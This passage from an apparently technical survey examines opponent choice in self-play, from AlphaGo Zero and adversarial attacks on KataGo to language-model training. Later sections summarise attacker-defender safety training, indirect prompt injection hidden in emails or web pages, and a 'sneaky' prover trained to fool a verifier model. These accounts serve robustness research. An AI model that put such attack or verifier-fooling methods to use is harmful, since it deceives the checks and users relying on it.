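Here $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $\pi_a$ is the target from the search, $v$ is the predicted result and $z$ the actual one. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

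REINFORCE makes a trap more likely whenever the opponent falls into it, even if a careful opponent would have punished it. If a search finds the careful reply, it visits the trap less often, which lowers the trap's target probability even in a game that the trap would have won. Every position also has a target regardless of who wins, so the targets are useful even when the players are unevenly matched.

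Search makes AlphaGo Zero a much stronger player. After a longer, 40-day training run, it had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it in a tournament with five seconds per move. The network can therefore learn from a player much stronger than itself without needing a stronger opponent.

However, the target isn't completely independent of the opponent. The same network suggests moves for both sides, so if it gives the refutation of a trap a very low probability, the search may never explore it. The predicted result $v$ is also learned from games the program played against itself. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search can repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

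This kind of search also suits Go better than poker, because the best move in a Go position doesn't depend on how the players got there. In poker, the value of calling a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs with that bet, so the search can't evaluate the position without a model of the opponent's policy.

### Old games are not old opponents

AlphaGo Zero still trains on past games, drawing positions uniformly from the latest 500,000. These games cover 20 iterations and about a tenth of the three-day run, so they come from many versions of the network if the best version changed often during that time. This replay buffer of recent games should reduce forgetting, because the network keeps training on positions that older versions reached.

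But the current network never has to beat those older versions. Suppose it develops a weakness that the version from ten iterations ago could exploit. That version played only itself in the stored games, so they contain no examples of it exploiting the weakness. With a pool, the two would play each other and the current network would start losing.

The training targets in old games also come from searches with earlier, usually weaker networks, so training on them pulls the current network slightly towards those networks' choices. Playing against a past snapshot from a pool does not have this effect if the program updates only on the learner's own moves.

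### Beating superhuman Go programs

Strong play against ordinary opponents doesn't guarantee low exploitability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much like AlphaZero. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

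An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so the adversary started against an early checkpoint and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

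They trained a second adversary against this protected version, using 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version of KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

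This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. This is a non-transitive cycle that includes one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary's method doesn't require superhuman calculation. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

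### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo lost none of 50 games against the original adversary, even when searching only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

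*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports further attacks on later versions. All the attacks in the table aim to capture a ring-shaped group.

| KataGo version | Protection | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| May 2023 | Some games start from ring attacks | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Continued training on ring attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
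| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't measure whether KataGo became more robust over time. It does show that after each repair, another attack of the same general kind still worked. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing power to reach the same win rate against the May 2023 version, so the training had made KataGo harder to exploit.

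### Would a pool have helped KataGo?

None of these experiments compares a Go program trained with a pool to one trained without. An ordinary pool of past versions would probably not have prevented the weakness, because none of them is likely to have used the ring attack. If earlier versions of KataGo had used it successfully, self-play would probably have exposed the weakness long before the researchers did.

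There is also some evidence that past versions shared the weakness. The attack on the final KataGo network worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. A pool of past versions could therefore have contained many that were vulnerable to the attack and none that used it.

A pool with exploiters, like AlphaStar's, is more promising. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods using populations of agents may be more robust than self-play but would take more computing, though they don't test this. Adding one frozen attacker probably wouldn't be enough, because KataGo learned to beat the original adversary and then lost to a retrained one. The exploiters would have to keep learning too.

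A fair test would train two Go programs with equal computing power, one with an opponent pool and one without, and then give new adversaries the same budget to attack each. Until someone runs this test, the attacks are evidence that latest-only self-play leaves serious weaknesses, but not that a pool would remove them.

### Keeping the policy from cycling

Regularised self-play changes what the learner optimises instead of whom it plays. The simplest version rewards the policy for staying random. Its *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities:

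$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi_a \ln \pi_a$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always plays one move and highest when all moves are equally likely. The training program adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the learner's objective, where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this reduces cycling. Under the replicator dynamic, the product of the three probabilities stays constant, but with an entropy bonus it follows

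$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(\pi_R\,\pi_P\,\pi_S) = \alpha\Bigl(-\sum_a \ln \pi_a - 3H(\pi)\Bigr)$$

The sum $-\sum_a \ln \pi_a$ is at least $3\ln 3$, and $H(\pi)$ is at most $\ln 3$. The right-hand side is therefore positive for every policy except the even mixture, where it is zero. The product rises towards its maximum of 1/27, and the current policy spirals in to the equilibrium without stored opponents or averaging.

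The bonus also introduces an error when the equilibrium isn't an even mixture. If a win with rock counts double, for example, the equilibrium is 25 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy settles at about 27, 50 and 23 per cent, with an exploitability of 0.03. A smaller bonus reduces this error but also damps the cycling more slowly, so some developers start with a large bonus and shrink it during training.

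A more general method pulls the policy towards a chosen reference policy $\rho$. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), each update picks the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta}$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of move $a$, $D$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first term rewards good moves, the second pulls the policy towards the reference, and the third keeps it close to the current policy $\pi_t$. If the reference plays every move equally often, the second term works like an entropy bonus. The learner never plays against the reference, so this policy doesn't have to be a good opponent.

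### Seven thousand training runs

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary policy gradient methods with enough regularisation could match more elaborate methods from game theory. It used five two-player games with hidden information: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

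These games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. The researchers wrote software that takes about 30 to 90 seconds to compute exact exploitability in these games, so they didn't have to rely on matches or trained adversaries.

The comparison covered seven methods. Three were policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD. Two others, neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, train against mixtures of past behaviour. The last two were ESCHER, which is based on a standard method for solving poker, and R-NaD, another form of regularised self-play.

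For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. In total, they did 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, each 10 million steps long.

The three policy gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in one version of Hex but mostly did badly. In the four board games, about nine in ten of PSRO's settings had an exploitability of at least 0.72, where 1 means losing every game to a best response. In a separate check, MMD had an exploitability of about 0.14 in one of these games and 0.20 in another.

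The weight of the entropy bonus mattered a lot. The best average results came from weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. Earlier comparisons may therefore have run PPO with too little regularisation, making latest-only self-play look worse than it is.

The study also tested exact fictitious play, without neural networks. After 512 rounds, it was 6 to 18 times as exploitable as the standard poker method in three of the board games. In the fourth, where the first player has a fixed strategy that always wins, both methods were almost perfect. That fits the earlier explanation of why fictitious play's slow averaging matters less when the best policy doesn't have to randomise.

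The results don't show whether a pool like AlphaGo's helps, because none of the seven methods combined PPO with a pool of snapshots. Neural fictitious self-play and PSRO also used DQN to learn their best responses, so the choice of learning algorithm could explain some of the gap. Rudolph and colleagues point out that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, and that longer runs might change the ranking.

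### One policy for every driver

Researchers also use large-scale self-play in driving simulators, where other drivers are not simply opponents. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one shared policy learns with PPO while controlling up to 64 agents in a scene. Training this way on thousands of recorded traffic scenes produced agents that reached over 99 per cent of their goals with few collisions, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

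Gigaflow (2025) trains a single policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists through massively parallel self-play. *SHRED* (2026) explains that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from extra inputs that change how the shared policy behaves. Such inputs can produce different kinds of road user without a separate stored network for each.

Copies can also learn to depend on each other. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies based on Gigaflow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They crossed junctions without collisions in purpose-built tests but relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. One possible remedy is to push policies towards human driving during training, as other researchers have done to keep self-play policies human-like. Old snapshots might help less if they had also learned to give way.

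These systems show that large-scale self-play can work without a pool, but they aren't evidence about exploitability. In traffic, all drivers can succeed at once, so the theory of two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply.

### Latest-only play against checkpoints in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares the two kinds of opponent. In Big 2, four players compete to get rid of their cards first. One PPO learner played only against its current policy, another against a mixture of its current policy and up to 20 saved checkpoints, and a third only against a hand-written strategy called Smart. Each trained for 320,000 games on a laptop, then played 1,000 test games against three copies of each test opponent. An average player would win 25 per cent.

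| Opponents in training | Wins against random players | Wins against a simple strategy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current policy and checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The current-policy learner did best against all three opponents, including Smart, which it had never faced in training. According to the paper, training against checkpoints uses up games on mistakes the learner can already punish. A second algorithm, which estimates the value of each move, also did 3.7 to 6.1 percentage points better without checkpoints.

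However, the PPO result is weak evidence. With 1,000 games each, two equally strong players would differ by at least 2.9 points about one time in five. Each learner also had only one random seed, so even a clear difference between the two trained networks could have come from luck in training.

The two learners may also have had different amounts of data. When the current policy controls all four seats, the program learns from all four players' moves. It doesn't learn from seats controlled by checkpoints, so the same number of games provides fewer training examples. This is a drawback of using a pool, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of easy games.

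The entropy bonus mattered more than the choice of opponent. Without it, the current-policy learner won 37.1 per cent of its games against Smart, compared with 43.5 per cent with a weight of 0.05 and 39.7 per cent with 0.10. These runs also used one seed each. All the test opponents follow fixed rules, so the results don't measure how the learners would do against an adversary trained to exploit them.

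### A fighting game with and without a pool

*FootsiesGym* provides a better-controlled comparison. In its fighting game, attacks, blocks and movement counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. One PPO learner played only against its current policy, with an entropy bonus that shrank from 0.1 to zero. Another used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) with the same network, learning settings and entropy schedule, but played 20 per cent of its games against a pool of 16 snapshots, favouring those it tended to lose to.

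The study also trained a PPO learner with a fixed entropy bonus and a fourth learner called EMAgnet. EMAgnet pulls the policy towards a network whose weights are a running average of the learner's past weights, so it uses past versions as a reference instead of as opponents. Each of the four methods ran with five random seeds, for 25 million training steps per seed.

The researchers first played the finished policies against each other, with 2,400 games for each pair of methods. PFSP had a positive average return against each of the other three methods. They then trained three new adversaries against each policy, or 15 per method. These adversaries did not do significantly worse against PFSP than against either version of PPO. They did worse against PFSP than against EMAgnet, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

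The matches suggest that a small pool can improve results against other trained players, even when the learner plays most games against itself. They don't show that PFSP's way of choosing snapshots caused the improvement, because the study has no version that draws snapshots uniformly.

The lack of a significant difference in exploitability doesn't mean that the pool had no effect, because a test with five trained policies per method could easily miss a moderate benefit. The adversaries also give only a lower bound on exploitability, and the researchers describe their tuning as naive.

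The two tests can give conflicting results. EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO in direct matches, but the new adversaries did better against it than against any other method. A study that reported only the matches would have ranked EMAgnet above PPO and missed this weakness.

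## Past versions as opponents in language-model training

Developers of language models also have to choose opponents when they train a model against itself or another model. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. A frozen copy can therefore serve as an opponent, as it does in Go. But the games are more varied than in Go, and one model may try to distinguish another's answers from human ones, check its solutions, play a text game with it, or trick it into doing something harmful.

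### Telling target answers from old ones

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. It starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of human answers. The model from the previous iteration writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the new model learns to prefer the human answers to these. (In the experiments, the "human" answers came from dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated.)

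For a prompt $x$ with human answer $y$ and old answer $y'$, training reduces the average of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \lambda\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the new model's probability for an answer, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the previous model's, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The loss falls when the new model raises the probability of the human answer by more than that of the previous model's answer. At the start of an iteration the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the new model doubles the probability of the human answer and halves that of the previous model's answer, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\lambda = 1$.

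The new model then becomes the opponent for the next iteration. Chen and colleagues define the algorithm to use only one past version. In their experiments they also reused the answers from the iteration before, so from the second iteration onwards the training data came from a very short recency window of two past versions.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's stored games, SPIN's stored answers can replace an old opponent, because the old model's answers don't depend on anything the learner does. Keeping a longer history of opponents would therefore only require storing more text.

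The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations. The first iteration added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. Training for longer on the first iteration's answers never matched the second iteration's score, which suggests that updating the opponent helps, although the second iteration also used twice as many examples.

Chen and colleagues don't test a longer history of opponents, and SPIN probably needs one less than a game-playing program does. The human answers stay the same throughout, so the learner has a fixed target and there is no obvious reason for it to cycle through the same strategies. The fixed target also limits how good the model can become.

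### Checkers that remember old tricks

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did keep earlier rounds of training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role.

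In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds. Each previous round supplies an equal share of these solutions, half of them correct and half incorrect. The prover then trains against only the newly trained verifier, so the verifier is the only one with a pool of past opponents.

Both models restart from their original weights every round, so the verifier must relearn each trick from the stored solutions. This avoids forgetting, and the verifier's training resembles fictitious play.

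The smaller verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds when Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier whose original training had used a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

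The helpful prover also solved more problems in later rounds, though fewer than a model trained only to be correct. As that model trained, its solutions became hard for people to check, and contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each one became less accurate. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds, and by the end those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed.

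The researchers tuned the mix of solutions from different rounds for one verifier size, based on whether robustness increased. The main experiments don't include a verifier trained only on the latest round, so they don't measure the effect of including older solutions.

### Text games and self-made questions

Many later methods use the latest version on both sides. In *MARSHAL* (2025), the same model controls every player in a range of competitive and cooperative games. *Search Self-play* (2025) has one model write questions and then answer them. If it answers a question correctly in three of four attempts, it earns an average reward of 0.75 for answering and a reward of 0.25 for writing the question. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also uses one model to write and follow instructions, on the grounds that a separate adversary would take extra memory and make training unstable.

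*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trains a model on a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. Training runs in three blocks of 75 updates, and in each block the model plays against a frozen copy of itself from the end of the previous block. When the final model played both roles, the seeker won by 17 points per match, compared with 6.8 before this training. The seeker therefore improved more than the hider, even though the training gave extra weight to correcting differences between the roles.

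In a separate run, the model was trained for 300 updates on games against a single frozen copy of its starting version. It then beat a simple rule-based player by about 27 points per match but lost to GPT-5.4 by about 11. Its results rose and fell across six checkpoints. The two runs differ in too many ways to tell whether replacing the opponent helped.

Researchers may have paid little attention to the choice of opponent because they were more concerned with finding enough games. According to *GameSmith* (2026), earlier work in this area trained on one to six hand-written games and identified the supply of games as the bottleneck.

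### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, an attacker model tries to provoke harmful behaviour and a defender model learns to resist. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the current version of a single model for both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer. It also wins if it makes the defender refuse a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

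They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender would answer every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model that scores the game. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so at equilibrium no prompt could push its score below zero. But latest-only self-play doesn't necessarily reach an equilibrium, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. The training also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, which may stabilise training in the same way as the regularised methods in the previous section.

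Liu and colleagues compared this method with training only one side. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, while the attacks from self-play were 17.8 per cent more diverse. Self-play also produced more robust defenders than training on a fixed set of attacks. These results suggest that a changing opponent is better than a fixed one, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare playing the latest version with playing a pool of past versions.

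*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a tool-using model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. Zhang and colleagues keep frozen pools of past attackers and past defenders. In some games, both players are current and both learn. In others, a current player meets a past opponent, and only the current player learns, using only the text it wrote.

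They trained one pair of models for each of four arrangements. The table gives the share of tasks that the defender completed without falling for an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts to the defender's behaviour.

| Past opponents in training | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| None | 51.7% |
| On the defender's side only | 52.2% |
| On the attacker's side only | 52.7% |
| On both sides | 54.1% |

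Using past opponents on both sides gave the best result, but the lead is small. With 1,187 test cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Over three repeats of the test, the average was 52.9 per cent without past opponents and 54.8 per cent with them. Repeating the test reduces the noise in testing, but not the chance that one training run was luckier than the other.

Most of the improvement came from parts of the training other than the opponent pools. The original model completed 39.6 per cent of tasks safely, and training against fixed attacks raised this to 46.7 per cent. Adding an attacker that learned alongside the model raised it to 52.9 per cent, and the pools added about 2 more points.

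The stored attackers were more useful for producing examples. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. Safe completion rose from 54.8 to 76.2 per cent, and the attacks' success rate fell from 25.8 to 0.2 per cent. In a matched test, examples produced with the stored attackers led to 75.4 per cent safe completion, compared with 65.0 per cent for examples produced with fixed attacks. The test didn't include examples from the latest attacker alone, so the gain may come from using trained attackers rather than from keeping old ones.

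Zhang and colleagues then froze the final defender and continued training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6 per cent. Six attackers succeeded between 15 and 31 per cent of the time against a defender that had trained with the pools but without the imitation stage, so training against past versions still left that defender fairly easy to exploit. The final defender may also have weaknesses that these attackers couldn't find, since they were built from the same base model.

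Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, ARLAS, in which only the defender trains against past opponents. OpenAI's attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) trains against a population of models.

### Choosing opponents from other models

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the opponents are other models that are learning at the same time. Two models answer the same instruction, and the rest of the group scores both answers from 1 to 10. Each model has a reputation, similar to an Elo rating, that rises and falls with its results and determines how much its scores count. A separate program, the "Stackelberg" part of the method, chooses the instructions before the models respond and favours those that have recently produced informative contests.

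Hahn and colleagues tested four rules for matching models as opponents based on the difference between their reputations. The tests used eight models and a set of maths problems.

| Matching rule | Iterations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences first, larger ones later | 2 | 87.8% |
| Always the smallest difference | 2 | 87.5% |
| Large differences first, smaller ones later (default) | 8 | 86.5% |
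| Always the largest difference | 2 | 86.1% |
| No group training | – | 85.7% |

The default rule did worse than two alternatives despite running for four times as many iterations. Hahn and colleagues caution that the final scores are not directly comparable because the runs differed in length. The differences are also small, with only 16 of the test's 956 problems separating the best rule from the worst. They report elsewhere that the best untrained model in this group scored 86.3 per cent, which would put the worst rule slightly below it.

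The results suggest that moving gradually to harder opponents helps. But the rule for choosing opponents uses only the size of the difference in reputation, so an opponent with a very different reputation could be much weaker instead of much stronger. None of the opponents is a past version of the model, so the experiment has little bearing on whether to keep snapshots.

### Where the comparison with board games fails

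Unlike games of Go, many contests between language models have no winner. About 41 per cent of the maths contests in Hahn and colleagues' group ended in a draw. A draw provides no training example in the version of their method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The attacker and the defender can also both succeed. Before the imitation stage, Zhang and colleagues' defender completed the user's task in 69.1 per cent of adaptive attacks but did so safely in only 54.8 per cent, so in about 14 per cent the attacker succeeded as well. To use a rule such as PFSP, which chooses opponents by win rate, researchers would have to decide how to count these cases.

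The reward often comes from another model, which the learner may be able to fool. Kirchner and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, and they kept training until fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were correct. An opponent pool doesn't solve this problem if the same flawed judge scores every game, because a trick that fools the judge can work against every opponent. Storing old solutions can help when the judge learns from them, as the verifier does. Another option, where the task allows it, is to use automatic checks, as Zhang and colleagues do for the defender's actions and the final state of its tools.

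Old versions of a language model also take more memory and computation to run than those of a game-playing network. Zhang and colleagues' defender has about 9 billion parameters, so one copy needs about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A pool of 25 would need 450 gigabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for Orsula's air hockey players. The opponent in AlphaGo's training ran its network once per move, but a language model runs once per token, so a 300-token message takes 300 runs of a much larger network.

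Finding strong attacks can be slower still. According to *SecPO* (2026), the fastest attacks that optimise the injected text directly take about one minute of GPU time per example. At that rate, producing one attack for each of AlphaGo's self-play games would take one GPU about 2.4 years. The alternative is to train an attacking model alongside the defender, which requires additional compute. Frozen attackers need no further training, but they must still generate a new attack for every game.

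*Beyond Successful Play* reduces the storage needed for past versions by saving each one as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Several old versions can then share one copy of the base model, although each still has to generate its own text.
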